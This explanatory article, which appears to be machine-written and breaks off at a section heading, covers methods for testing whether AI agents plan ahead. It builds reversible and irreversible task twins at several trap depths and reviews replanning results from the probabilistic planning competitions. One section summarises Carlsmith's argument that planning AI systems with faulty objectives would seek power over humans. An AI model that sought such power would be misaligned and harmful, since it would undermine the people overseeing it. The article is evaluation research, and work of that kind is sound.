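# Testing whether AI agents plan ahead, using irreversible actions and delayed consequences

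## What the tests are meant to tell apart

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out a task through a series of actions such as editing files, calling tools or making moves in a game. It can reach the right result by working out beforehand where its actions will lead, or by trying something, checking the result and fixing any error. To find out how much an agent relies on each method, researchers build tasks that penalize trial and error or make actions impossible to undo.

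Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug report in a benchmark. One edits a file, runs the project's tests, reads the error message and tries again until the tests pass on the twentieth run. The other reads the code, works out a fix, makes it and runs the tests once. The benchmark counts both attempts as solved. Something similar happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, where an agent scores if its final patch passes the tests. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) compare two successful repairs of the same bug in the testing tool pytest. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, took 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered.

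A record of ten clean steps does not show whether an agent planned ahead, because good habits or a memory of the published fix could produce the same steps. Grading the records more finely helps only a little. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) graded 1,136 successful runs by eight models on the same benchmark and classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes", which reached a working patch through blind retries, circular edits, missing checks or a jumbled order of work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% between models. A Lucky Pass does not necessarily mean that the agent failed to plan, since an agent that skips its checks is relying little on feedback, and the grade depends partly on how closely a run resembles other successful runs.

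Counting the tests an agent writes has a similar problem. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% of them, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 83.6% and solved 74.4%. When a revised prompt asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of 500 tasks, the same number as before. But an agent that writes no test files can still run the project's existing tests, so GPT-5.2 may have used plenty of feedback. When feedback is freely available, the record shows only how an agent chose to work, and an evaluator has to change the task to find out how the agent would perform without feedback.

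### The basic terms

*When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an LLM agent as a language model that reasons, plus the tools or interfaces that carry out its actions. The *environment* is whatever those actions affect, such as a code repository, a website or a game board. The environment responds to each action, and *feedback* is any part of that response that shows whether the action worked, such as an error message, a test result or a new state.

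A *policy* is the rule that takes an agent from what it has seen so far to its next action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write what it has seen as a history

$$h_t = \langle o_0, x_1, o_1, \dots, x_t, o_t \rangle,$$

where $o_0$ is the instruction, each $x_i$ is a call the agent made to the environment, and each $o_i$ is what came back.

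If transitions involve no randomness, the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ determine the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$.

- An *irreversible action* is one whose effects no later action can undo, or can undo only at a cost that matters to the score. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting the only copy of a file.
- A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

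An irreversible action does not always lead to a dead end. A traveller who burns a bridge after crossing it can still reach a destination that lies ahead. But an action that takes an agent from a state where it can still reach the goal to a dead end must be irreversible, because an agent that could undo the action could still succeed.

*Internal planning* means choosing an action because of consequences the agent has worked out several steps ahead, before trying anything in the environment. *Reactive correction* means doing what looks best now, observing the result, and repairing the error. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of reactive correction in which an agent failed eight times to run one test file, repeatedly using a command that could not find a required module, then switched to the right test runner and passed all 31 tests.

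An agent can correct its errors intelligently without planning ahead. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) separates an agent that repeats the same call after an error from one that recognises the type of error and changes strategy, and treats only the change of strategy as a sign that the agent uses a model of its surroundings. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't test for planning ahead, because both agents start thinking about the problem only after the error has happened, when an agent in a dead end can no longer recover.

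### Two senses of "internal"

The psychologist Kenneth Craik, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), argued that the nervous system models the outside world because a model lets it test actions without carrying them out, just as an engineer can compare bridge designs without building each one and sending a train over it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, also uses models this way. Marlos Machado, in his 2026 lectures at the University of Alberta, defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond, and planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. His definition includes computation during training whose results the agent later follows by habit. Internal planning as defined above is narrower, because the agent must work out the consequences when it makes the choice.

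"Internal" planning here means planning inside the agent, including in written reasoning, rather than by trying actions in the environment. For example, an LLM has planned internally if it writes out what would happen if it deleted a table and leaves the table alone for that reason. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues make the same distinction. They let an agent call its own model any number of times without adding to the history $h_t$, which grows only when the agent calls the environment.

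Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often use "planning" to mean a process in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Written reasoning does not count as planning in this sense.

The tests address the first sense directly. An evaluator controls what the environment returns and watches what the agent does. A pass doesn't show whether the agent looked ahead in text or in its activations, and evidence about the activations has to come from examining the network's internals. Evaluators need to watch the agent's actions even when they can read its plan, because a written rationale may not reflect the computation behind an answer, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) adds that an agent can state a plan that would reach the goal and still be unable to anticipate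 how the environment will change. Many of the agents in that work were also reluctant to use a simulator that would have shown them those changes.

### Three idealised agents

The differences are clearest in three pure cases. The *greedy agent* takes whichever next step looks best and deals with the result afterwards. The *replanner* plans a whole course of action, assuming every action will work as intended, and makes a new plan when something unexpected happens. The *contingency planner* also considers what may go wrong and chooses steps that will let it cope if that happens.

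Suppose the task is to move customer records into a new database table and free the space used by the old table. Nobody has made a backup, and the copying tool silently loses rows one time in twenty.

The greedy agent immediately deletes the old table to free space, which destroys the records. The replanner looks two steps ahead, sees that deletion would destroy the records it has to copy, and copies them first. This works in nineteen runs out of twenty. In the other run, the copying tool loses some rows without reporting an error, so nothing prompts the replanner to make a new plan. The contingency planner counts the rows before it deletes anything and copies again if some are missing. This check adds a step to every run, including the nineteen in twenty where no rows are missing.

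If the agents can restore deleted tables and an error message reports any missing rows, all three finish the job. A score based only on completion then does not distinguish them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, write the greedy rule as

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat r(s, a, T(s,a)),$$

where $\hat r$ scores a single step. An agent that looks ahead adds up the scores of all $H$ steps in a course of action and compares the totals instead:

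$$R = \hat r_1 + \hat r_2 + \dots + \hat r_H,$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the score of the $k$-th step.

A contingency planner would have to consider several possible outcomes of each action, because it does not assume that $T$ will give the expected result. If every action in a test has its expected result, the planner has no extra outcomes to consider, so the test cannot distinguish it from a replanner.

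Both people and AI agents mix planning with repair. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined play on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Human players recovered from 916 of the 1,002 attempts that missed their aim (91%), and LLM agents recovered from 728 of 822 (89%). The agents' figures come only from successful runs, so they don't show that agents recover as well as people do, but they do show that even successful agents rely on repair a good deal.

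The mixture also changes with the situation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the same models two versions of each task, one asking for a complete plan in advance and one letting the agent act step by step, with any inapplicable action ending the attempt. The best result was 77.5% of the solvable tasks with a complete plan and 40% with step-by-step action, both from GPT-4o. An agent acting step by step could still have made a full plan first and then carried it out, so the environment did not force this drop. These are older models without training for long reasoning, each run once on 40 solvable tasks, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Still, they are a reason to ask how much of an agent's success on a given kind of task depends on looking ahead, rather than treat planning as something it either has or lacks.

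### The core prediction

If an evaluator takes away easy feedback or makes early errors permanent, a greedy agent's score should fall sharply and a planner's should fall little. The greedy agent relies on repairing its errors, and these changes either remove the information it needs for repair or make repair impossible. A planner avoids most of those errors in the first place, but its score will still drop somewhat because its model of the environment is never perfect and feedback would have corrected it. The test therefore depends on how far each score falls, since a low score on the harder version alone does not show whether an agent plans.

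Wang and colleagues give the prediction some mathematical support. They consider any scoring rule for single steps that ranks action $a$ above action $b$ in some state. For any horizon of two or more steps, they prove that there is an environment, consistent with those scores, in which the greedy agent earns nothing while the best course of action earns an arbitrarily large reward. The environment places the reward behind $b$ and nothing behind $a$. This is a worst-case result, and it does not establish how often ordinary tasks have this structure.

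In one set of experiments, an LLM answered questions by following links through a network of facts. The researchers marked *traps*, first steps that scored well immediately but led to a poor region of the network. The greedy version took the trap 55.6% of the time, and a version that simulated a few steps ahead took it 23.6% of the time. Beam search, which keeps several paths open but still ranks them by their step scores, did worse than either, at 71.9%. After a first error, the greedy version recovered in 5.4% of cases and the lookahead version in 22.4%. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap. In this setting, then, looking ahead helped almost entirely by improving the first step.

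I would not apply these percentages to current agents. The default model was the small Llama 3.1 8B, and in coding, explicit search has so far brought agents only small gains. Wang and colleagues also assume from the outset that ordinary step-by-step written reasoning is greedy. A test should determine whether it is, since a model can use written reasoning to follow an action's consequences ten steps ahead.

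### Carlsmith's agentic planning condition

Testing whether agents plan ahead matters in practice because people want to use them where mistakes are permanent. Sahoo and colleagues warn that agents that succeed by repeated trial and error may behave unpredictably when tests are expensive or actions are irreversible, though they did not test this.

Planning is also central to a well-known argument about catastrophic risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) examines the claim that advanced AI systems with faulty objectives would seek power over humans, because power helps with almost any objective. The argument concerns systems with advanced capabilities, "agentic planning" and "strategic awareness". A system engages in agentic planning if it pursues objectives by making plans from models of the world and carrying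 them out. Without something like this, a system could not choose an action for the power it would bring later, so the argument would not apply to it.

A system meets Carlsmith's condition if it uses a model of how actions cause outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm, as long as the system does something "close enough" to this for others to predict its behaviour on that basis. MuZero qualifies because it learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, but a thermostat does not. He leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies, since it follows complex strategies over long games of StarCraft but may or may not represent their long-term consequences. A system that generates a plan, such as a language model completing the text of a business plan, qualifies only if it does so to promote its objectives.

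The standard is about predicting behaviour, so behavioural tests are directly relevant to it. An agent that avoids traps it has never met, when they can be recognised only by their later consequences, is acting as the condition describes, at least within that task. This does not show whether the agent has strategic awareness, which requires a model broad enough to represent the consequences of having power over people and the real world. Nor does it show what objectives the agent would have outside the test, where nobody has given it a goal.

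Carlsmith does not assume that the system's objectives are long-term or constant, that it maximises anything in a formal sense, that outsiders can easily tell whether it is planning, or that it plans in all circumstances. The last point may be the most awkward for an evaluator, because a system that falls into every trap in one test may still plan in other settings.

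## Setting up the comparison: conditions, predicted scores and sample size

An agent that solves 3% of a set of hard tasks may be unable to plan, but it may also lack knowledge the tasks require, misuse a tool, or make errors while carrying out a sound plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed how easily errors of this last kind can look like bad planning. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them at each turn which word to look up, and asked only for the running total. The task required no planning, and most of the models almost always got the first step right. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning.

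Comparing scores on two versions of the same task separates these causes better, provided the versions differ in only one respect, because missing knowledge or a confusing tool lowers both scores. The evaluator also measures whether the drop in score between versions grows when the consequences of an error come later.

### Four versions of each task

In one example task, an agent must pass through five junctions to get from a building's entrance to its exit. At each junction it picks a door, and only one door leads onward. The agent has a complete map, so it could trace every route before moving. In the irreversible version, each door locks behind the agent. The *reversible twin* is a copy of the task that differs only in letting the agent undo its mistakes. Here the doors stay open, so the agent can walk back and choose again.

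The evaluator also varies *trap depth*, the number of steps an agent must look ahead to see that an action is a trap. In a shallow trap, the wrong door opens into a room with no other door, while in a deep trap it opens into a corridor that heads towards the building's exit but dead-ends six rooms later. Crossing depth with reversibility gives four versions of each building. All four should have the same tools, the same instructions, the same number of junctions and maps of about the same length, because a deep version with a much longer map would also test how well the agent handles long inputs.

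An evaluator needs to define *reversible* exactly before building the twin. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as reversible if another action restores the environment to its earlier state. It also defines a task's reversibility ratio, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the tools the task provides, so an evaluator can compute it before any run to confirm that the twins differ as intended. The paper separates the state of the world from what the agent knows. Walking back to the junction restores the world, but the agent still remembers the dead end. The twin should normally leave that memory intact, because reactive correction depends on it.

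A reversible twin task can make the agent less cautious as well as making its errors less serious. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a reservation when two reservations fitted the description. They also ran 13 of the agents on a version in which the tool's description said the action was reversible and a second tool could restore the record. Agents that had held back acted more often in this version. An evaluator should therefore count runs in which the agent refuses or stops early separately from runs in which it picks a wrong door. Hiding the locks would not solve the problem, because an agent cannot plan around a consequence it hasn't been told about.

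### Predicted scores

A simple model shows what scores to expect. All the figures computed from it in this section are illustrations, not measurements of any agent.

Suppose a task contains $k$ decisions and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If errors are final, the agent succeeds only by getting all $k$ right the first time:

$$S_{\text{irr}} = p^k.$$

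Now suppose the agent notices every error and can try again, up to $n$ independent tries per decision. It fails at a decision only if all $n$ tries fail, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. It gets through all $k$ decisions with probability

$$S_{\text{rev}} = \left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^k.$$

Suppose a task has five decisions with deep traps and allows up to four tries at each. A stepwise agent judges each door by how promising the next room looks, so it chooses correctly half the time. Within four tries, it gets through one junction with probability $1 - 0.5^4 = 0.9375$, and through all five with probability $0.9375^5$, or about 0.72. When the doors lock, it has only one try at each junction, and its score drops to $0.5^5$, about 0.03. A planner that traces the corridors on the map and chooses correctly 95% of the time scores almost 1.00 with retries and $0.95^5$, about 0.77, without them.

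Real agents break the assumptions in several ways. Sinha and colleagues use the formula $p^k$ but show one way it fails. When they planted wrong answers in a model's earlier turns, its later accuracy fell, although models trained for long reasoning were largely unaffected. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task and found that the formula described success better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of the long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The paper is a single-author preprint that tested mostly older models, so it supports the formula as a rough guide at most.

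The retry formula also depends on how the agent responds to failure. Extra tries don't help an agent that repeats the same failed choice, while an agent that remembers which of two doors failed needs only two tries and would score 1.00 on the twin instead of 0.72. The agent must also notice its error. If it never does, the twin gives the same score as the locked version. A long corridor hides the error until the agent reaches the end, so the twin has to let the agent return all the way to the junction.

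For these reasons, evaluators should also run *reference agents*, scripted programs of known design, on the same tasks. They can use a script that always enters the most promising next room to measure the score that stepwise choice gets in these buildings, without assuming that tries are independent.

### Why trap depth has to vary

When the traps are shallow, both agents in the illustration can see the dead end from the doorway. If each gets 99% of these decisions right, both score about 1.00 with retries and $0.99^5$, or about 0.95, without them.

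| Illustrative agent | Traps | $p$ | Reversible | Irreversible | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Shallow | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stepwise | Deep | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Planner | Shallow | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Planner | Deep | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

A test with only shallow traps would rate these agents as equal, and it could also penalise an agent for errors unrelated to foresight. An agent that understands the map but types the wrong door number one time in ten has $p = 0.90$, and its score falls from 1.00 to 0.59 when the doors lock. Irreversibility alone therefore measures how reliable an agent is at each step. Longer tasks increase the penalty. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that success drops to a chosen level $s$ after $\ln s / \ln p$ decisions. With $p = 0.99$, success falls to one half after 69 decisions, however far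 ahead the agent looks.

The stepwise agent's score falls 64 percentage points more on deep traps than on shallow ones, and the planner's falls 18 points more. This *difference of differences* is the main measure. Ordinary slips affect shallow and deep versions about equally, so subtracting one fall from the other removes most of their effect. The planner's figure is above zero because tracing six rooms gives more chances for error than looking into one. Reference agents help show how large a gap is worth attention.

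The comparison needs at least two planning depths, and more are better. Wang and colleagues prove that in some environments where greedy choice earns nothing, simulating a single step ahead is enough to get the best possible result. Passing such a test shows only one step of foresight.

Testing agents with traps at several depths can reveal differences that a single depth would miss. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) compares two methods of searching chess moves. Minimax examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while UCT samples lines and explores the promising ones further. The paper defines a trap's level as the number of moves in the opponent's forced win after the bad move. UCT recognised traps at level 3 but was likely to miss those at level 5 and above. In one position with a level-5 trap, it rated the losing move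 at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. Both methods look ahead, and a test limited to level-3 traps would have missed the difference between them. An evaluator who builds traps at depths of one, three, five and seven steps can plot the fall in score at each depth and see how far ahead an agent plans.

### When scores are close to 0 or 1

How far a score can fall depends on where it starts. In the illustration, a weak agent with $p = 0.2$ on deep traps would score 0.07 with retries and 0.0003 without, a fall of only 7 points, against 23 for the planner. Ranking agents by absolute fall would make this weak agent look like the best planner. Its score falls so little because it starts near zero, which is called a *floor effect*. Mittal describes a real case in which a model with one billion parameters scored low at every task length, so its flat results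 could be mistaken for stability.

Reporting the ratio of the two scores helps here. The planner keeps 77% of its reversible score when errors become permanent, the stepwise agent keeps 4%, and the weak agent keeps less than 1%. But the ratio becomes very unstable when the reversible score is close to zero.

Log-odds, $\ln\left(S/(1-S)\right)$, are a common alternative because they stretch the scale near 0 and 1. They work well for comparing deep with shallow traps within the irreversible condition, where the planner's log-odds fall by 1.7 and the stepwise agent's by 6.4. Between the reversible and irreversible deep conditions, however, the planner's log-odds fall by 9.1 and the stepwise agent's by only 4.4, which reverses their order. This happens because the planner's predicted score with retries is 0.99997, and log-odds are very sensitive to small differences that close to 1. In a real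 sample of 200 tasks, the planner would probably solve all of them, and its log-odds would be infinite.

Estimating $p$ for each decision avoids some of these problems. The irreversible score gives

$$\hat p = S_{\text{irr}}^{1/k}.$$

The planner's estimate goes from 0.99 on shallow traps to 0.95 on deep ones, and the stepwise agent's goes from 0.99 to 0.50. The estimate also carries its uncertainty in a readable form. Suppose the stepwise agent solves 6 of 200 deep irreversible tasks. A 95% Wilson interval, which stays accurate for proportions near 0 and 1, runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. This corresponds to a $p$ between 0.42 and 0.58. For a planner that solves 155 of 200, $p$ lies between 0.93 and 0.96. The reversible score gives a second estimate,

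$$\hat p = 1-\left(1-S_{\text{rev}}^{1/k}\right)^{1/n}.$$

If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, one of the model's assumptions is wrong. The agent may learn from its failures, or become more cautious when the doors lock.

Both estimates assume that tasks are about equally hard. Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks and has $p = 0.5$ on the rest. Its average irreversible score is 0.52, which gives an estimate of 0.88, and this is wrong for both halves. Running each task twice reveals the difference in difficulty, because both runs succeed on 50% of tasks, compared with only 27% if every task had a success rate of 0.52.

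The same problem arises in measurements of how long a task agents can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time could explain results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Later analyses concluded that the chance of failure declines during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of average success cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of a task help to tell these cases apart if the runs are independent. Real tasks seem to vary greatly in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected under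 independence.

No choice of scale removes the difficulty entirely. As *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can always remove an interaction if the lines on its graph do not cross. The lines in the illustration do not cross, since both agents do worse when errors are permanent and the planner stays ahead throughout. If they did cross, no such rescaling could remove the interaction. For example, suppose a persistent stepwise agent with $p = 0.6$ takes up to eight tries at each door, while a planner with $p = 0.95$ never goes back. The persistent agent scores 1.00 to the planner's 0.77 when the doors stay open, but 0.08 to 0.77 when they lock. A reversal like this is stronger evidence than any difference in how far the two agents' scores fall.

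### How many tasks the comparison needs

The difference of differences adds up the random error of four scores. If each condition $c$ has $N_c$ independent tasks and a success rate $S_c$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\frac{S_c(1-S_c)}{N_c}}.$$

With 200 tasks in each condition and a success rate of 0.5 (the worst case), the standard error is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25/200}$, or 7.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 14 points either way. With the planner's illustrative scores, the margin would be between 6 and 7 points. Comparing two agents involves eight scores, which widens the worst-case margin to about 20 points. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many tasks.

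*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect that is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Here that is about 20 points, so the test will not reliably detect a difference as small as the 14-point margin. The rule in the post's title assumes that the effect differs between two groups by half the average effect. That assumption does not fit the stepwise agent, because almost all of its drop in score happens on deep traps, so 200 tasks per condition are plenty. The rule is more relevant to an agent whose score drops by 25 points on deep traps and 15 on shallow ones.

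Using the same buildings in all four conditions makes the comparison more precise. Some buildings are harder than others, and subtracting an agent's score on one version from its score on the twin removes much of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a paired difference between scores $A$ and $B$ on $N$ tasks as

$$\frac{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{N}.$$

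The more the two scores rise and fall together, the more pairing helps. If every pair of versions had a correlation of 0.5, the worst-case margin would shrink from about 14 points to 10. Pairing doesn't help when one version is so hard that the agent always fails it, because a constant score can't vary with the other score.

Repeated runs reduce a different kind of error, the variation in what an agent does on the same task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest statistically significant difference between typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 when the evaluator also averages over many answers to each problem. These figures compare two models on identical questions, so the benefit may be smaller for twin tasks, which differ on purpose. In Miller's worked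 example, where difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1, four runs per task halve the variance of the average score, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. Miller also warns against setting a model's sampling temperature to zero to make its answers repeatable, since this can change the average score and make scores vary more between tasks.

Small samples can reliably detect only large effects. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared methods on their 40 solvable tasks with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where two methods got different results. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before giving its plan, it solved nine tasks it had otherwise failed and failed one it had otherwise solved, a net gain of 20 percentage points. This gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for making 20 comparisons, which raised the required difference to at least 25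 points.

A large number of tasks can also be misleading if they come from a few templates. Two hundred buildings based on ten floor plans may provide little more information than ten buildings, because an agent that misreads a plan will fail on all its variants. Miller found that on one reading test, the correct standard error, which allows for such groups, was three times as large as the one that ignores them. The evaluator should group the results by template when calculating the margin, or write more templates.

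Evaluators have to test directly the difference between an agent's fall on deep traps and its fall on shallow ones. Finding a significant fall on deep traps but not on shallow ones doesn't show that depth mattered, because falls of 15 and 13 points could land on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The research-methods blog Data Colada points out this error, and also criticises researchers who choose the dividing line after seeing the data. Evaluators should therefore decide before the first run which depths count as deep, how many retries to allow and how to treat refusals.

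Two checks can show whether the whole procedure works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The earlier method it adapts also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the method should detect. In the building test, an evaluator can run the reversible version twice as a null test and use the scripted stepwise agent as a positive control. If the scripted agent's score shows no extra fall on deep traps, the traps are faulty and other agents' scores on them mean little.

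### Reading the pattern of results

In the table below, a "fall" means that the score is lower in the irreversible version than in the reversible one, by clearly more than the margin of error. Real results will often lie between two rows, and reference agents help to place them.

| Result | What it suggests | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Falls only on deep traps | The agent handles single steps reliably but depends on retries when consequences lie further ahead. | That it never looks ahead. It may look three steps ahead when the trap needs six. |
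| Falls on both shallow and deep traps | Retries were hiding ordinary errors at each step. | Poor foresight, unless the fall on deep traps is clearly larger. |
| Falls on neither | The agent avoids the traps on its first try, as a planner would. | That it worked out the consequences. It may have a *cached policy*, learned habits that pick good actions in familiar situations, or it may make no use of retries. |
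| Low in all four versions | The tasks are too hard for the agent, for whatever reason. | Anything about planning. The evaluator needs easier tasks on which the reversible score leaves room for a fall. |

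## Choosing tasks with dead ends that foresight can avoid

Comparing reversible with irreversible tasks measures planning only if looking ahead changes an agent's chance of success. A set of tasks can easily lack this property, as planning researchers learned in 2004 when a program that ignored risk won their first competition on planning under uncertainty.

### A replanner wins the planning competition

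Entrants to the International Probabilistic Planning Competition received a complete description of each task, including the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. Their programs sent one action at a time to a server, which chose an outcome at random and returned the new state. Each program had up to 30 attempts at a problem, and the organisers counted how many reached the goal. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities, although most entrants used methods that take them into account.

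Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe its method:

1. It rewrites the task so that every action has a single, certain outcome.
2. It passes the rewritten task to FF, a fast planner for tasks without randomness, which returns a sequence of actions leading to the goal.
3. It carries out the sequence and checks each new state against the one it expected.
4. If the state is unexpected, it makes a new plan from there.

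The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. If a gripper picks up a block three times in four and otherwise drops it, this version treats the pickup as certain to succeed. A later version turned every outcome into a separate action with a certain result, so FF could choose between "pick up the block" and "drop the block". That version includes every outcome, but it plans as if it could choose which one occurs.

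FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran the later version on the same problems afterwards. Averaged over the nine domains (families of problems), it reached the goal in 77% of attempts, compared with 54% for the official winner.

It did so well partly because FF searches quickly and partly because a program could recover from mistakes in many of the tasks. In Blocksworld, where a program stacks blocks into a tower, a dropped block lands on the table and the program can pick it up again. Yoon and colleagues conclude that most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

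Two driving tasks from 2004 show how much the replanner relied on this. In one, a driver can choose a route with spare tyres along it or a route without any, and a flat tyre with no spare is a dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 attempts (23%), while the best entrant succeeded in all 30. The other task was roughly a reversible version of the first, because the driver could phone for a spare at a cost. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in every attempt at that task.

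FF-Replan also struggled on the other 2004 tasks with dead ends. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi, moving two disks at once saves time but carries a greater risk of a dead end. FF-Replan's likeliest-outcome version never succeeded and its all-outcomes version succeeded 11 times, against 17 for the best entrant. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block may detonate when the program puts it down and destroy whatever is underneath. A careful program puts blocks down on one it does not need until they have detonated. FF-Replan succeeded in only 3 attempts with the likeliest-outcome version and 5 with the all-outcomes version, but every other entrant scored zero. A task this hard cannot be used to tell which programs plan for failure, even if its dead ends are avoidable in principle.

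The 2006 results are less tidy. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in each domain.

| Domain | Dead ends | FF-Replan, likeliest outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 77 | 86 | 100 |
| Elevators | No | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Random | No | 73 | 100 | 65 |
| Zeno World | No | 7 | 100 | 27 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
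| Drive | Yes | 0 | 71 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| Schedule | Yes | 0 | 51 | 54 |
| Tireworld | Yes | 69 | 82 | 91 |

The all-outcomes version beat every official entrant in three of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues examined two of the five and found that the 2006 Exploding Blocksworld problems were much easier than those of 2004, because a program could usually succeed without considering explosions. In Tireworld, many problems did not require a careful choice of route, and on those that did, the replanner seems to have succeeded through luck with its tyres. So a task doesn't necessarily test whether an agent can avoid dead ends just because the domain's rules allow them.

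The two versions also differ greatly. Zeno World resembles a 2004 travel task in which each journey needs a final action that rarely works. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so the 2004 winner could not find a plan that reached the goal. Dead ends did not cause that failure, which is a reason to try more than one replanner before concluding that replanning fails on a task.

### When replanning loses

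Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out what a task needs if ignoring the probabilities is to hurt a planner. They called such tasks "probabilistically interesting". The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* restates their formal definitions as three conditions:

- More than one route leads from the start to the goal.
- The agent's choices affect which route it takes. At some state, two actions lead onto a route with different probabilities.
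- The agent can avoid a dead end, but not trivially. At some state on the way to the goal, one action carries a higher risk of the dead end than another, and either action could still lead to the goal.

The third condition rules out the most tasks. Blocksworld fails it because it has no dead ends. A task also fails if every route carries the same risk, since no choice makes the agent safer, or if the dangerous action can never lead to the goal, since a replanner would have no reason to include that action in its plan. In the earlier database example, the replanner avoided deleting the only copy of the customer records because doing so could never lead to the goal.

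Little and Thiebaux illustrate the conditions with a climber on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works, because someone will put the ladder back. Climbing down without the ladder carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The task doesn't reward speed, so the best plan is to call for help.

Whether a replanner finds this plan depends on how it removes the probabilities:

- If it keeps only the likeliest outcome, it treats the unaided climb as safe. Climbing takes one action, while calling and then using the ladder takes two, so it picks the shorter plan and survives 60% of the time.
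- If it makes every outcome a separate action and charges one unit for each, the safe descent is still available for one unit. It climbs, with the same result.
- If it makes every outcome a separate action but charges $-\ln p$ for an outcome with probability $p$, the safe descent costs $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. Calling for help costs $-\ln 1 = 0$, as does using the ladder, so it calls.

Neither of the first two replanners can recover from a fall by making a new plan. But the replanner that penalises unlikely outcomes can make the opposite mistake in a slightly different task. Suppose a call brings one of three neighbours at random, each puts a ladder against a different wall, and the climber gets down safely whoever comes. The replanner judges an action by the single likeliest route that follows it. Each neighbour's route has a probability of one third and so a penalty of $-\ln(1/3) = 1.10$. This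 is more than the 0.51 penalty for climbing down unaided, so the replanner doesn't call. A contingency planner adds up the probabilities of all three routes and calls for help.

According to the blog post, any planner that discards the probabilities will do worse on a task that meets the three conditions, yet one of the post's own replanners solves the climber task perfectly. An evaluator can use the conditions to find tasks where replanners might do worse, but should then run some replanners to check.

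The conditions also apply only when reaching the goal is all that counts. If the number of actions also matters, a replanner can do worse than other planners even without dead ends. In the 2006 Blocksworld domain, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan took 73 actions per successful attempt, while an entrant that solved every problem took 37.

### Which agents a dead end can separate

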